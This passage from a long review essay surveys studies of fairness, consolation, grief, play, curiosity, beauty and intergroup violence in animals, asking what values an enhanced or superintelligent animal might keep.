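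Brosnan had expected species in which both parents raise the young to respond to unequal treatment, because the parents cooperate so closely, but mostly they did not. Brosnan now suggests that a mate is too valuable to lose over the difference between a grape and a piece of cucumber. This is plausible, and male marmosets tested alongside their mate do respond more to unequal treatment when they have no offspring with them. But Brosnan proposed this explanation after the results came in, so it needs new tests.

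Most of the evidence from corvids comes from *Behavioral Responses to Inequity in Reward Distribution and Working Effort* (Wascher and Bugnyar, 2013), which tested six carrion crows and four ravens. The birds traded a stone for grape or for a better reward, cheese. They completed 90% of the trades when both birds got the same food, and 74% when they got grape and their partner got cheese. But they completed only 70% when they traded alone for grape with cheese in view, so the drop had little to do with the partner.

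Another behaviour, refusing the food after handing over the stone, fits inequity aversion better. This happened 74 times when the partner was getting cheese and 20 times when the bird was alone, although one crow accounted for 28 of the 74. The birds also traded less when their partner got the same food without working for it. Disappointment about food quality can't explain this, though a bird that sees its partner fed without working may simply expect the same.

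New Caledonian crows showed no sensitivity to unequal rewards in *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*. They also did not seem to understand that they needed a partner to solve the task, so they may have had no reason to compare their rewards with another crow's.

### Unfairness or disappointment?

A monkey may refuse cucumber because its partner got a grape, which would be inequity aversion. But seeing the grape may just make cucumber less appealing, or the monkey may expect grapes because it earned them for the same task before. It may also be disappointed in the human, who could have given it a grape.

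Inequity aversion differs from the other explanations because it depends on what the partner gets. If the monkey objects to inequality, it should refuse more often when a partner gets the grape than when the experimenter shows the grape and nobody gets it. If it is only disappointed, the partner should make no difference. Finding a difference would not quite settle the matter, because a partner noisily eating a grape also draws attention to grapes. But if there is no difference, it is hard to maintain that the monkey is comparing its reward with its partner's.

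In 2017 Jan Engelmann and his colleagues tested whether disappointment in the human explains why chimpanzees refuse food. Each of nine chimpanzees put a tool into an apparatus and was given the worse of two foods, either by a person or by a machine that a hidden experimenter worked with strings. The chimpanzees refused more often when a person handed out the food. They refused less often when a partner next door got the better food, which is the opposite of what inequity aversion predicts.

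*Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment in which twelve macaques pulled a lever for food that arrived on a conveyor belt. Macaques that got their food from a human refused it more often than those that got it from a machine.

Oberliessen and Kalenscher argue that a chimpanzee disappointed in this way could still feel unfairly treated and blame the human, without caring what the other chimpanzee got. It would have to realise that the human could have treated it better, which is a fairly sophisticated thought. So an animal could resent bad treatment without objecting to inequality.

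Dogs are harder to explain in this way. In the usual experiment, a person repeatedly asks two dogs for a paw. According to *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a dog that gets nothing stops giving its paw sooner when the other dog is getting food than when there is no other dog. If it were only disappointed in the person, the other dog should not matter. However, dogs in these experiments kept giving their paw for bread while the other dog got sausage, so they objected only to getting nothing at all.

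### Pooling the experiments

Most of these studies tested only a handful of animals, so Ritov, Völter and colleagues asked other researchers for their original data and analysed it together in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024). They obtained data from 23 of the 30 qualifying studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every study, an animal could accept or reject what it was offered, and 20 of the 23 used the trading task.

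The table gives their main estimates. A positive number means animals refused more often, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | All species | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 0.257 (p = 0.09) | −0.075 (p = 0.81) | 0.375 (p = 0.29) |
| Better food on show, against none on show | 0.513 (p = 0.03) | 0.549 (p = 0.10) | 0.980 (p = 0.17) |
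| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | −0.001 (p = 0.99) | −0.079 (p = 0.82) | 0.332 (p = 0.29) |

The second row means that the odds of a refusal were about 1.7 times as high when better food was in view. The third row is the most informative, because it separates the effect of a partner getting the better food from the effect of seeing that food. Across all species, a partner getting the better food made no difference on average. The result was much the same when Ritov and colleagues included only species in which researchers had previously reported inequity aversion.

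These estimates are not very precise. The third comparison used 17 of the studies, and its margin of error runs from a partner's better treatment lowering the odds of refusal by about a third to raising them by about 40%. The analysis could therefore have missed a modest effect. Even the effect of disappointment was not statistically significant for chimpanzees or capuchins alone. Ritov and colleagues had planned only the first comparison in advance.

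Still, people who went through equivalent procedures refused more often when a partner got a better deal, beyond what disappointment alone would explain. The method can therefore detect inequity aversion in a species that clearly has it. The seven missing studies are unlikely to change the result, since only one of them reported inequity aversion.

The more serious limit is that the analysis covers only accept-or-reject tasks with two animals. It leaves out all the research on dogs, which generally measures how long a dog keeps obeying. It also leaves out tasks in which animals work together for food, where a sense of fairness would be most useful.

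Brosnan had already argued that refusal is a demanding test. An animal has to give up food to show that it minds, so it may notice unfairness but put up with it. Dogs that accept a worse reward, for example, later spend less time near both the experimenter and the other dog. Schweinfurth and Call found that capuchins were less likely to refuse unequal rewards if researchers restricted their food around the time of testing. Ritov and colleagues reply that hunger should also reduce refusals caused by disappointment, yet they found an effect of disappointment. Their reply seems right, although hunger might suppress the motive to object to unfairness first if it is the weaker one.

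The type of task matters too. Schweinfurth and Call reviewed the experiments in 17 studies of capuchins. None of the five experiments in which monkeys got food for free found inequity aversion, compared with five of the ten that used trading and four of the five in which monkeys pulled a bar or a drawer to deliver food. But the typical experiment had only about eight monkeys, and some laboratories found inequity aversion repeatedly while another never did. By contrast, *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* notes that experiments have consistently found that capuchins return the favour when another monkey shares food.

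### A newer result from bonobos

The pooled data included only five bonobos. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) has since reported two experiments with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo.

In the first, the bonobos traded a plastic tube for carrot or apple while their partner got either the same food or a grape. Radovanović and colleagues combined the results with older data, for a total of nine bonobos. The odds that a bonobo would trade were about three times as high when both got the same food. However, the bonobos refused in only 57 of the 1,138 new trials. They could see grapes in both conditions, but the experimenter picked one up only when the partner was going to get it, so the bonobos may have expected one themselves.

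The second experiment repeated Engelmann's test with either a person or a machine handing out the food. Bonobos tested with the machine refused food more often when a partner got better food than when they were alone. Inequity aversion predicts this, but disappointment about the food or in a human does not. Bonobos tested with a person showed no such difference, even though a person had also handed out the food in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this.

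The machine group included only three bonobos, so the result justifies little more than further study of bonobos. If it holds up, bonobos would object to getting less than a companion but, as adults, do nothing to feed one.

### Getting more than one's share

An animal that objects to getting less could be acting out of self-interest, so Brosnan thinks a true sense of fairness must include some concern when others get less. Chimpanzees are the only species she reports refusing food for this reason. In a 2010 experiment by her group, chimpanzees were more likely to refuse a preferred food when their partner got a worse one than when both got the preferred food. They refused even more often when they got less themselves.

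Human children also react more strongly to getting less than to getting more. In a comparison of seven cultures, children in all seven objected to getting less than a peer, but children in only three objected to getting more. We therefore shouldn't expect any animal to give up a larger share readily.

Other species seem comfortable with getting more than a partner. *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* reports that macaques showed more stress and aggression after working together if they got the smaller reward than if both got the same. Getting the larger reward had no such effect.

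The capuchins that could choose how to divide food are a partial exception. In a 2010 experiment that Schweinfurth and Call describe, the monkeys preferred an equal division to one that favoured themselves when their partner was a subordinate. The preference disappeared when an opaque screen hid the subordinate. They had no preference when a dominant monkey was in view, and favoured themselves when the screen hid it. In a second study, they preferred an equal division only when both monkeys had worked for the food.

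A monkey that cared about equality for its own sake should behave the same way whether or not a screen hides its companion. These capuchins may have been responding to their companion's visible reaction, or they may have lost track of the companion when they couldn't see it.

Brosnan and de Waal have proposed that species first evolve a dislike of getting less than a partner, and that some later evolve a dislike of getting more, because an animal that takes too much loses its partners. Capuchins provide some evidence that sharing the better rewards benefits the dominant animal. Pairs had to pull in a tray together, and sometimes one side held better food than the other. When the dominant monkey always took the better side, the pair often failed to cooperate, even on trials with equal rewards. Pairs that took turns succeeded more often, and even their dominant members got more food as a result.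 But a monkey could learn to take turns just to get more food, without disliking an unequal split in its favour.

### Chimpanzees and the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game gives the responder more power than the impunity game does. A proposer offers the responder a share of some money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Economists have repeated the game thousands of times, and Oberliessen and Kalenscher report that the vast majority of people reject offers they think unfair.

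In 2007 Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had chimpanzees play a simple version of the ultimatum game with raisins. The proposer chose between two trays, each with a fixed division of ten raisins, and pulled one part of the way. The responder could then pull it within reach of both, or leave it, in which case neither could eat. Responders accepted almost any offer that gave them something, including two raisins when the proposer could have offered five. Proposers usually chose whatever gave them more.

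Darby Proctor and her colleagues, among them Brosnan and de Waal, got a different result in 2013. Their proposers chose between two tokens, one that split the food equally and one that gave the proposer most of it. Proposers chose the equal split more often when they needed the partner to hand the token to the experimenter than when the partner had no say. Young children behaved similarly.

But no responder ever rejected an offer. Jensen and his colleagues objected that the responder's choice is the test for a sense of unfairness, and that the chimpanzees had again accepted whatever they could get. The results of the two experiments differ only for proposers. Even if Proctor's result is right, her chimpanzees shared equally when they needed their partner and were less generous when they did not, so a chimpanzee powerful enough to need nobody would have little reason to share.

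### Helpers and hinderers

Fairness also involves judging how others treat one another. Psychologists have studied this in infants with a short film in which a shape with eyes keeps trying to climb a hill. One character pushes it up and another pushes it down. Infants preferred the helper in the first study, in 2007, but a large replication across many laboratories has since found no such preference in infants under ten months.

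Adult bonobos that watched films of this kind preferred the hinderer, and did so again when human actors played the parts. Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare, who ran these experiments in 2018, suggested that the hinderer looked dominant and that bonobos want powerful allies. Consistent with this, bonobos in a further test preferred a shape that pushed another out of its place.

Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025), in *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, showed the same films to twelve Tonkean macaques, a tolerant species. The macaques then pointed to paper cut-outs of the characters, choosing the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times. They had watched the films only about 40% of the time, and it is unclear whether they saw the shapes as living things, so the result is weak evidence that they don't care who helps.

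Animals have more often favoured the helper in tests with human actors. Hirel and colleagues cite experiments in which chimpanzees and orangutans preferred a person who had shared food with somebody else. Capuchins, squirrel monkeys and marmosets avoided people who had traded unfairly with another person. These animals noticed how a person treated others, but they may only have been working out who was likely to feed them.

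In *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025) removed this incentive by giving chimpanzees the same food whatever they chose. Four chimpanzees and 16 students watched 200 clips in which one individual did something to another, such as grooming or hitting it. After each clip, they touched one of the two individuals on a screen. Thirty other people had rated, on a six-point scale, how much each action benefited the recipient. For each additional point, the chance of touching the one who acted rose by about 2.7 percentage points. Brocard and colleagues found no clear difference between chimpanzees and humans.

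Touching a figure on a screen is probably a poor measure of moral approval in either species, so these choices don't show that chimpanzees approve of kindness as much as we do. The viewers chose between the individual who acted and the one on the receiving end, never between a helper and a hinderer. They may also have been avoiding aggressors, and they tended to touch whichever individual moved more. The students had only a slight preference for kind individuals, although they presumably disapprove of hitting.

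### Resentment, equality and impartial judgement

Of the human responses to unfairness, resentment at being wronged oneself has the clearest counterpart in animals. Brosnan describes an experiment in which chimpanzees punished a partner more often when it stole their food than when an experimenter moved the food to it. The partner ended up with the food either way, so the chimpanzees were reacting to the theft rather than the unequal outcome. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* describes another experiment, in which chimpanzees could get rid of food that was out of their own reach. They did so no more often when another chimpanzee was eating it, so they evidently mind being robbed more than they mind another chimpanzee having food they lack.

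There is much less evidence that animals care about equality itself. The main evidence is a 2010 study in which chimpanzees turned down preferred food, and the finding that capuchins shared equally with subordinates they could see. Neither result shows that the animals would want two others to get equal shares when their own share was not at stake.

Some animals show signs of impartial judgement in how they deal with fights. Brosnan notes that in several species, powerful individuals break up conflicts without taking sides, even when their own relatives or allies are involved. Bonobos that call for help after an attack sound different depending on whether they started the fight, so they may have some sense of whether they deserved it.

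These observations of behaviour leave the motives uncertain. A dominant animal benefits from a peaceful group and can stop a fight without judging who was in the wrong. If an enhanced chimpanzee kept only this motive, it might end violence among its subjects without ever considering whether any of them deserved redress.

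## Do animals value company, play and discovery?

People care about more than helping and fairness. Most also want love, friends, games, new places and beautiful things, and would find a future without any of these bleak even if everyone in it behaved well. An enhanced animal with no interest in justice might still love its companions and enjoy playing with them.

### Attachment to particular individuals

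People who love someone do not usually accept a substitute, and some animals are attached to individuals in a similar way. *On the nature of grief* (Dashti and Goncalves, 2026) describes an experiment with zebra finches, which mate for life. When researchers separated males from their mates, the males' stress hormones rose even if they had other males for company. The levels returned to normal within 48 hours of the mate's return, but a new female did not have this effect.

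Male prairie voles, small rodents that live in pairs, spend extra time investigating bedding that smells of a missing partner, but not bedding that smells of a stranger. About 30% of males that live with a female never form a preference for her, and they do not search for her when she is gone. After four weeks apart, even bonded males can pair with a new partner.

Company also seems pleasant in itself. Primates groom one another for longer than cleanliness requires, and grooming releases the brain's own opioids, according to *From Sweeping to the Caress*. Animals given a drug that blocks these opioids become more eager to be groomed, while morphine makes them less interested in social grooming. *Virtual social grooming in macaques and its psychophysiological effects* cites evidence that grooming others relaxes macaques, as being groomed does.

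Evolution may have favoured grooming because it wins allies, but a monkey can enjoy grooming without thinking about allies. If it became superintelligent and no longer needed allies, it could still want the company. The morphine result is less encouraging, since a clever enough monkey might find a quicker way to get the feeling it gets from grooming.

### Making up and comforting

Reconciliation is friendly contact between former opponents soon after a fight. Consolation is friendly contact from a bystander that relieves another individual's distress. Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen described both in chimpanzees in 1979. Brooker, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees overlap in sexual behaviour patterns during social tension*, recorded 13 reconciliations among bonobos and 31 among chimpanzees at two African sanctuaries. Friendly contact after fights included embracing,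 kissing and grooming, and bonobos touched genitals more often than chimpanzees did.

Animals that like each other touch often anyway, so contact after a fight may have nothing to do with the fight. Researchers therefore watch the loser for some minutes after a fight, and then for the same length of time on another day, when it has not been fighting. Suppose a friend preens a raven two minutes into the first period and seven minutes into the second. This pair of observations counts as evidence that the fight prompted the contact, because the contact came sooner after the fight. It would count as evidence against if the contact had come sooner on the ordinary day.

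*Do Ravens Show Consolation?* (Fraser and Bugnyar, 2010) applied this method to 152 fights among 13 hand-reared ravens in Austria. On average, a bystander made friendly contact with the loser sooner after the fight than on the control day in 38% of pairs, and later in 15%. Former opponents made friendly contact after only 16 of the fights, too few to establish that ravens in the group reconciled. Ravens can leave a flock more easily than most primates can leave their group, so they may have less need to make peace with an enemy.

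The ravens that approached the loser of a fight were mostly on good terms with it, and losers were not significantly more likely to attack bystanders after a fight than at other times. Losers sometimes take out their frustration on whoever is nearby, but these findings do not fit the idea that bystanders approach to protect themselves. If they did, the birds most at risk of attack should do most of the approaching. The bystanders also had closer relationships with the loser than with the winner, which does not fit the idea that they were making peace on the winner's behalf, as relatives of the winner sometimes do in baboons.

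Bystanders were also more likely to approach after fierce fights, when the loser was presumably more upset. This carried some risk, since another raven attacked the comforter soon afterwards in 6 of 64 cases. These findings fit consolation well, but Fraser and Bugnyar did not measure whether the losers calmed down. They also did not record calls, so some losers may have called for comfort. When they accounted for how friendly each pair usually was, only relatives stood out as comforters.

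Bonobos provide more direct evidence that comforting works. *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others* used self-scratching as a sign of anxiety. After a bystander consoled them, bonobos scratched about half as often as in the control periods. However, bonobos that received no contact after a fight did not scratch significantly more than usual, so the contact relaxed the consoled bonobos but may not have relieved distress from the fight. In another group, described in *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin*, losers were less likely to be attacked again after contact with a bystander, whether they sought it or the bystander offered it. But their anxiety returned to normal only when the bystander offered the contact.

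In *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) reassure others in distress*, Plotnik and de Waal (2014) studied how elephants respond to distress from any cause, because elephants rarely fight within their families. They watched 26 elephants, most of them unrelated, at a camp in Thailand and recorded 84 occasions when one spread its ears, raised its tail and trumpeted or roared. Others usually came over within a minute and touched it with their trunks, often on the genitals or inside the mouth. They did this far more often than in control periods, and mostly without the distressed elephant approaching them first.

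Plotnik and de Waal call this "reassurance" because they could identify what had upset the first elephant in only 12 of the 84 cases. The other elephants may have noticed the same threat and huddled together because they were frightened too.

The same problem affects most studies of consolation. Watching a fight is stressful, and *Monkey see, monkey feel?* points out that a bystander may touch the loser to calm itself. Hooper, Meekins and colleagues (2021), in *Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation*, ruled this out by upsetting the female while her mate was away, so that he had not witnessed anything stressful when he returned. Strange males sometimes force themselves on female jackdaws in the nest, so the researchers played the sound of an unknown male landing on the nest-box. They also used videos of six real attacks.

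The males did not comfort their mates. They tended to visit less often and be less affectionate than before, although jackdaws pair for life and need each other to raise their young. The males may not have realised how upset the females were, because after the recordings the females called differently but otherwise showed few of the signs of distress the researchers expected. Wild birds also have less time for comforting than birds in an aviary, because they have to find food and watch for danger. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a strong bond brings human-like sympathy.

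Many monkeys do not seem to console. Fraser and Bugnyar cite a study of Japanese macaques in which mothers did not try to comfort their own young after an attack. Among bonobos, comforting depends on age and upbringing. Kordon, Webb and colleagues followed 83 bonobos over a decade for *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos* (2024). Those raised by their mothers consoled others less as they grew older, and orphans consoled at a low rate throughout. A single adult bonobo chosen for enhancement, particularly an orphan, might therefore be one that seldom comforts others.

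### Responses to the dead

An orca named Tahlequah carried her dead calf for 17 days and more than 1,000 kilometres. This looks like grief, but what animals do with a body is often hard to interpret. Elephants commonly touch their dead, and *Viewing the rare through public lenses* suggests that they may use touch to learn how another elephant is doing. Baboons will groom almost anything with fur. *Mating Attempts and Sustained Interest Behaviors of Wild Boars* describes boars trying to mate with a dead one.

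Dashti and Goncalves think that lasting changes after a loss are better evidence. Infant monkeys that lose their mothers often call and search at first, then later huddle and eat little. Researchers call these stages protest and despair. Adults respond less consistently. Among wild chacma baboons, stress hormones rose for about a month in 22 females that had lost a close relative, but not in females that had lost nobody. The bereaved females then groomed an average of 3.79 companions, up from 1.86. They approached companions themselves, and no baboon seems to have come to comfort them.

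Johnson, Talyigás and Carter (2025), in *Macaque mothers' responses to the deaths of their infants*, compared 11 bereaved rhesus macaques with 11 similar females without infants. They expected the mothers to be listless and to eat and groom less. Instead, the mothers rested less than the other females for two weeks and otherwise behaved much the same. They may have been in the protest stage of grief, or they may not have been grieving at all. None of the infants had lived longer than 17 days, so the bond may have had little time to form.

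Chimpanzees may respond to another's loss. After a female called Moni had a stillbirth at Burgers' Zoo in the Netherlands, the friendly contact she received roughly tripled within a month. Five chimpanzees that had not touched her in the previous month approached her and began to do so. The largest increase came from a female that had once had a stillbirth too. This is only one case, but researchers had six months of observations for comparison and could rule out several other explanations, such as curiosity about the body.

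Whether any of this is grief depends partly on whether grief requires a concept of death. Adult humans who grieve usually know that the dead will not return. *Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons* (Avilés de Diego, Dal Pesco and Fischer, 2026) leaves open whether other animals have even a rudimentary sensitivity to death. There are hints that some notice a change when another dies. *Responses to dying and dead adult companions in a free-ranging, provisioned group* reports that a low-ranking male macaque sat within two metres of a dead male he had always avoided in life.

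Dashti and Goncalves write of "grief-like" behaviour in animals because animals may not understand death, but they point out that people readily accept that small children grieve before they understand it. An enhanced animal, such as a superintelligent baboon, would probably soon understand that death is permanent, so whether it grieved would depend on whether it missed the one who had died.

### Play

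Researchers do not have a single agreed definition of play, but *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 report on fur farming, notes that they broadly accept five criteria from the biologist Gordon Burghardt:

- the behaviour has no obvious immediate use;
- the animal does it voluntarily and finds it rewarding in itself;
- it differs in form or timing from the serious version, as play-fighting differs from fighting;
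- the animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way like a caged bear's pacing;
- the animal is healthy and relaxed.

Play is common in young mammals and also occurs in many birds. Some animals, including dogs and gorillas, keep playing as adults. Keas have a play call, and *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* describes an experiment in which idle keas began playing when they heard recordings of it. They often started a new game instead of joining one already under way, so the call seems to put them in a playful mood. There are also scattered reports of play in fish. *Gills Just Want to Have Fun* cites one in which three cichlids repeatedly knocked over a self-righting thermometer.

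Bumblebees provide surprising evidence of play. In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues gave 45 bees a clear path from their nest to food, with small loose wooden balls on one side and fixed ones on the other. The bees left the path and rolled balls 910 times in total, and one bee did so 117 times. They never tried to feed from the balls or mate with them, and after their first roll they visited the loose balls more than the fixed ones.

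In another experiment, bees reached their food sometimes through a blue chamber and sometimes through a yellow one, and only one of the colours ever had balls in it. When they later had to choose between the two chambers, both empty, they tended to choose the colour that had contained balls. Both chambers had led to food, so food cannot explain the preference. This is good evidence that bees find rolling balls rewarding, although it doesn't establish that they feel anything like fun.

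Octopuses may also play. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) describes nine octopuses, three of which learned to unscrew a test tube to get shrimp. All three then played with the floating cap, letting the current take it and catching it again more than five times in a row. The cap had sealed in the food, but they ate the shrimp before playing and ignored the empty tube. The researchers saw this only eight times. Still, most octopuses live alone, so play may not depend on a social life, and an enhanced octopus might enjoy games without caring for anyone.

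An animal with a strong desire to play might not endorse that desire on reflection. Mazzini, Senn and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive-like behavioural traits in pet dogs with extreme motivation for toy play*, tested 105 dogs that loved toys, including some recruited because their owners thought them obsessive. They classed 33 as showing signs of addiction. These dogs stared at a toy on a high shelf or struggled to open the box it was in, and paid less attention to an owner inviting them to play. Human gamblers often wish they could stop, and a dog able to reflect on its craving for a ball might wish the same.

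### Curiosity

Curiosity matters here partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky counts the human dislike of endless repetition among the values whose loss could ruin a future. Animals explore, but they often find food that way, so exploration alone doesn't show that they value discovery. Around 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of pins and latches. They learned to take it apart and kept doing so without a food reward. Soon afterwards Robert Butler found that monkeys shut in a box would learn which coloured panel to push just to look out for half a minute. But they had little else to do in the box, so they may have wanted relief from boredom more than knowledge.

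In *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes* (2019), Maya Wang and Benjamin Hayden proposed a stricter test of curiosity. A curious animal should give up some reward for information it cannot immediately use, and give up more when there is more to learn. Earlier experiments had found that monkeys would sacrifice some of their drink to find out sooner whether they had won a gamble. But pigeons also prefer gambles that announce the result early, even when these gambles reward them less often, probably because a light that signals food is itself attractive. Wang and Hayden avoided this problem by offering monkeys a look at what they would have won if they had chosen differently. The monkeys gave up some of their drink to see this, and gave up more when the answer was less predictable.

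The information concerned only the prizes in a game, which is much narrower than human curiosity about things like the stars. Wild animals are also often afraid of new things. Sofia Forss and her colleagues reported in 2015 that wild orangutans avoided unfamiliar objects for months, whereas orangutans in zoos soon approached them. Bernd Heinrich found in the 1990s that young ravens inspect nearly everything new but lose interest in whatever they can't eat, while adult ravens are wary. Safety and upbringing evidently make a big difference, and an enhanced animal with nothing to fear might be much more curious than its wild relatives.

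### Beauty

Male bowerbirds in Australia and New Guinea build stick structures, called bowers, only for courtship, and decorate them with objects such as shells, bones and flowers. Great bowerbirds put smaller objects near the bower and larger ones further away, which changes how big the display looks to a female standing inside. When John Endler and his colleagues reversed the order, the males restored it. Laura Kelley and Endler reported in 2012 that males whose arrangement produced a more regular pattern from the female's viewpoint mated more often.

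Biologists disagree about what females get from such preferences. Charles Darwin thought females simply had a taste for beauty, while Alfred Russel Wallace thought ornaments appealed to them only as signs of vigour. Many biologists now hold a version of Wallace's view, in which only a healthy male can produce a fine display. Richard Prum defends Darwin's side in *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017). If some females like long tails, their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters tend to inherit the preference. The taste and the tail can then spread together without the tail indicating anything else about the male.

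Nancy Burley and Richard Symanski found evidence that some tastes do not track quality. They attached small feather crests to the heads of zebra finches, a species that has no crest, and females preferred males with white ones. The preference could not have evolved as a way of judging crests. It may be a by-product of how the birds' eyes and brains work, a third explanation alongside Wallace's and Prum's. Each could explain different ornaments.

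For an enhanced bowerbird, the evolutionary explanation may matter less than it seems. Even if good bowers indicate healthy males, the female presumably responds to the bower without thinking about health. A more serious doubt is whether she would care about bowers when she wasn't looking for a mate. Birdsong is more promising because many birds also sing alone or in flocks outside courtship. Lauren Riters and Sharon Stevenson found in 2012 that male starlings and zebra finches came to prefer a place they associated with this kind of singing, but not one they associated with singing to a female.

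Human and animal tastes overlap to some extent. For *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals* (2025), Logan James and his colleagues played pairs of animal sounds to more than 4,000 people. The sounds came from 16 species, and earlier experiments had shown which sound in each pair the animals preferred. People tended to prefer the same sound, especially when the animals' preference was strong. This suggests that some tastes come from features of hearing that many species share.

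A shared preference for certain frog calls does not mean that humans and other animals like the same art. In 2007 Josh McDermott and Marc Hauser let tamarins and marmosets choose between music and silence by moving around a maze. The monkeys preferred silence, even to a lullaby, whereas people in a similar test preferred the music. An enhanced marmoset might not value music either.

### Ends and missing goods

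The clearest sign that an animal wants something for its own sake is that it keeps seeking it without getting any other reward. Several species play in this way, and some monkeys seek information in this way. The attachment of finches and voles to a particular partner comes close, because another companion does not satisfy them. Some birds also seem to enjoy singing. It is less clear that animals comfort others for its own sake, since they may be trying to calm themselves, and a taste for ornaments may be only part of wanting a mate.

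Other human goods, such as storytelling, worship, and work that only later generations will enjoy, have no known animal counterpart. People also want to understand things far beyond their own lives, such as how the universe began or whether there are infinitely many primes. A superintelligent raven could surely do mathematics, but it might do so only to get something else.

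## How do the same animals treat rivals, outsiders and the weak?

Nearly all the helping, comforting and play described so far took place among animals that knew one another. Most humans would be strangers to an enhanced chimpanzee or dolphin, and perhaps rivals for land. How its species treats outsiders may therefore be a better guide to how it would treat us, and chimpanzees and dolphins often treat outsiders much worse than animals they know.

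### Killing between chimpanzee groups

*Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) counts 152 known or suspected killings in records from 18 chimpanzee communities. Observers saw 58 of these, inferred 41 from evidence such as a body with many bite wounds, and suspected the other 53, for example because a healthy animal had vanished. Of the 99 victims in the observed and inferred cases, 62 belonged to a different community from their killers. Males made up 92% of the attackers, and in attacks on other communities the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. Unweaned infants were the most frequent victims. Attackers sometimes took an infant and let its mother go, although they could apparently have killed her too.

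Wilson and colleagues found that none of their three measures of human influence had a clear effect on this violence, although some anthropologists blame people for it. Researchers at Gombe in Tanzania, for example, gave chimpanzees bananas for years, which may have made them fight over food. The three measures were whether people had regularly fed the chimpanzees, how large the protected area was, and how much each site's director thought people had disturbed it. Communities with more males and denser populations killed more often, although each of these effects became uncertain when Wilson and colleagues changed which cases they included. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees. There were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site people had altered most.

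The anthropologist Brian Ferguson replied in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive* that such measures are too crude. Logging destroyed the chimpanzees' food in some forests, but in one it led to the growth of trees that fed them better. He also pointed out that 17 of the 29 killings of grown chimpanzees by other communities happened within ten years, at Gombe and Ngogo. In the remaining 416 years of observation, such killings happened about once every 35 years.

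Wilson and most of his co-authors answered in a letter that Horgan published in *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*. They noted evidence of killing at seven of the eight sites where people had never fed the apes. This seems to rule out feeding as the main cause, though not every other kind of disturbance. Ferguson's point about clustering shows that chimpanzees are not constantly at war, but evolution can favour a disposition that is rarely acted on if it brings a large benefit when it is.

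Killing neighbours apparently benefited the Ngogo chimpanzees greatly. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that they killed 21 neighbours between 1998 and 2008. They then took over land where 13 of the victims had lived, which enlarged their territory by 22%. Females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. An infant's risk of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. Fruit had not become more plentiful, so the most likely explanation is the extra land, along with fewer neighbours left to kill infants. But this is one community, with no similar group for comparison.

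The Ngogo chimpanzees have since turned on one another. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the community began to divide in 2015 and had become two separate groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of the Western group made 24 attacks on the Central group and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Another 14 Central males, none of whom had seemed ill, disappeared, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*.

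Some of these chimpanzees had been companions for years. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) mentions that the male hierarchy was changing and several males who may have held the community together had died the year before the trouble began. Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split only about once in 500 years, so this is not typical behaviour. Still, it shows that a chimpanzee can stop being friendly to a companion who comes to belong to another group.

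### Bonobos fight more often but rarely kill

Researchers have never confirmed that a wild bonobo deliberately killed another. Bonobo groups often meet peacefully, and members of different groups groom each other and share food. However, *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2024 that led to an infant's death. Four females and a male attacked Rose, a female from another group, and minutes later a juvenile from the attackers' group was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. The juvenile's adolescent brother then took the infant, dragged her along the ground and dropped her. The siblings' mother carried her for a day and moved the infant's head towards her nipples, but probably had little or no milk. The infant died the next afternoon.

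Gareta García and colleagues think this was closer to a failed adoption than to infanticide, because nobody attacked the infant during the fight and the female who ended up with the infant looked after her. Bonobos at another site have successfully adopted infants from other groups. Still, a group attacked Rose, an outsider, and she lost the infant as a result.

Male bonobos are also less peaceful than their reputation suggests. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed 12 male bonobos and 14 male chimpanzees for more than 9,000 hours in total. Aggressive acts involving these males were 2.8 times as frequent in the bonobos, and physical attacks were three times as frequent. But male bonobos seldom attacked females, who often outrank them, and had allies in only 1% of their attacks, compared with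 13% for the chimpanzees. The researchers suggest that chimpanzees fight less often because their opponents can bring allies, which makes fights more dangerous.

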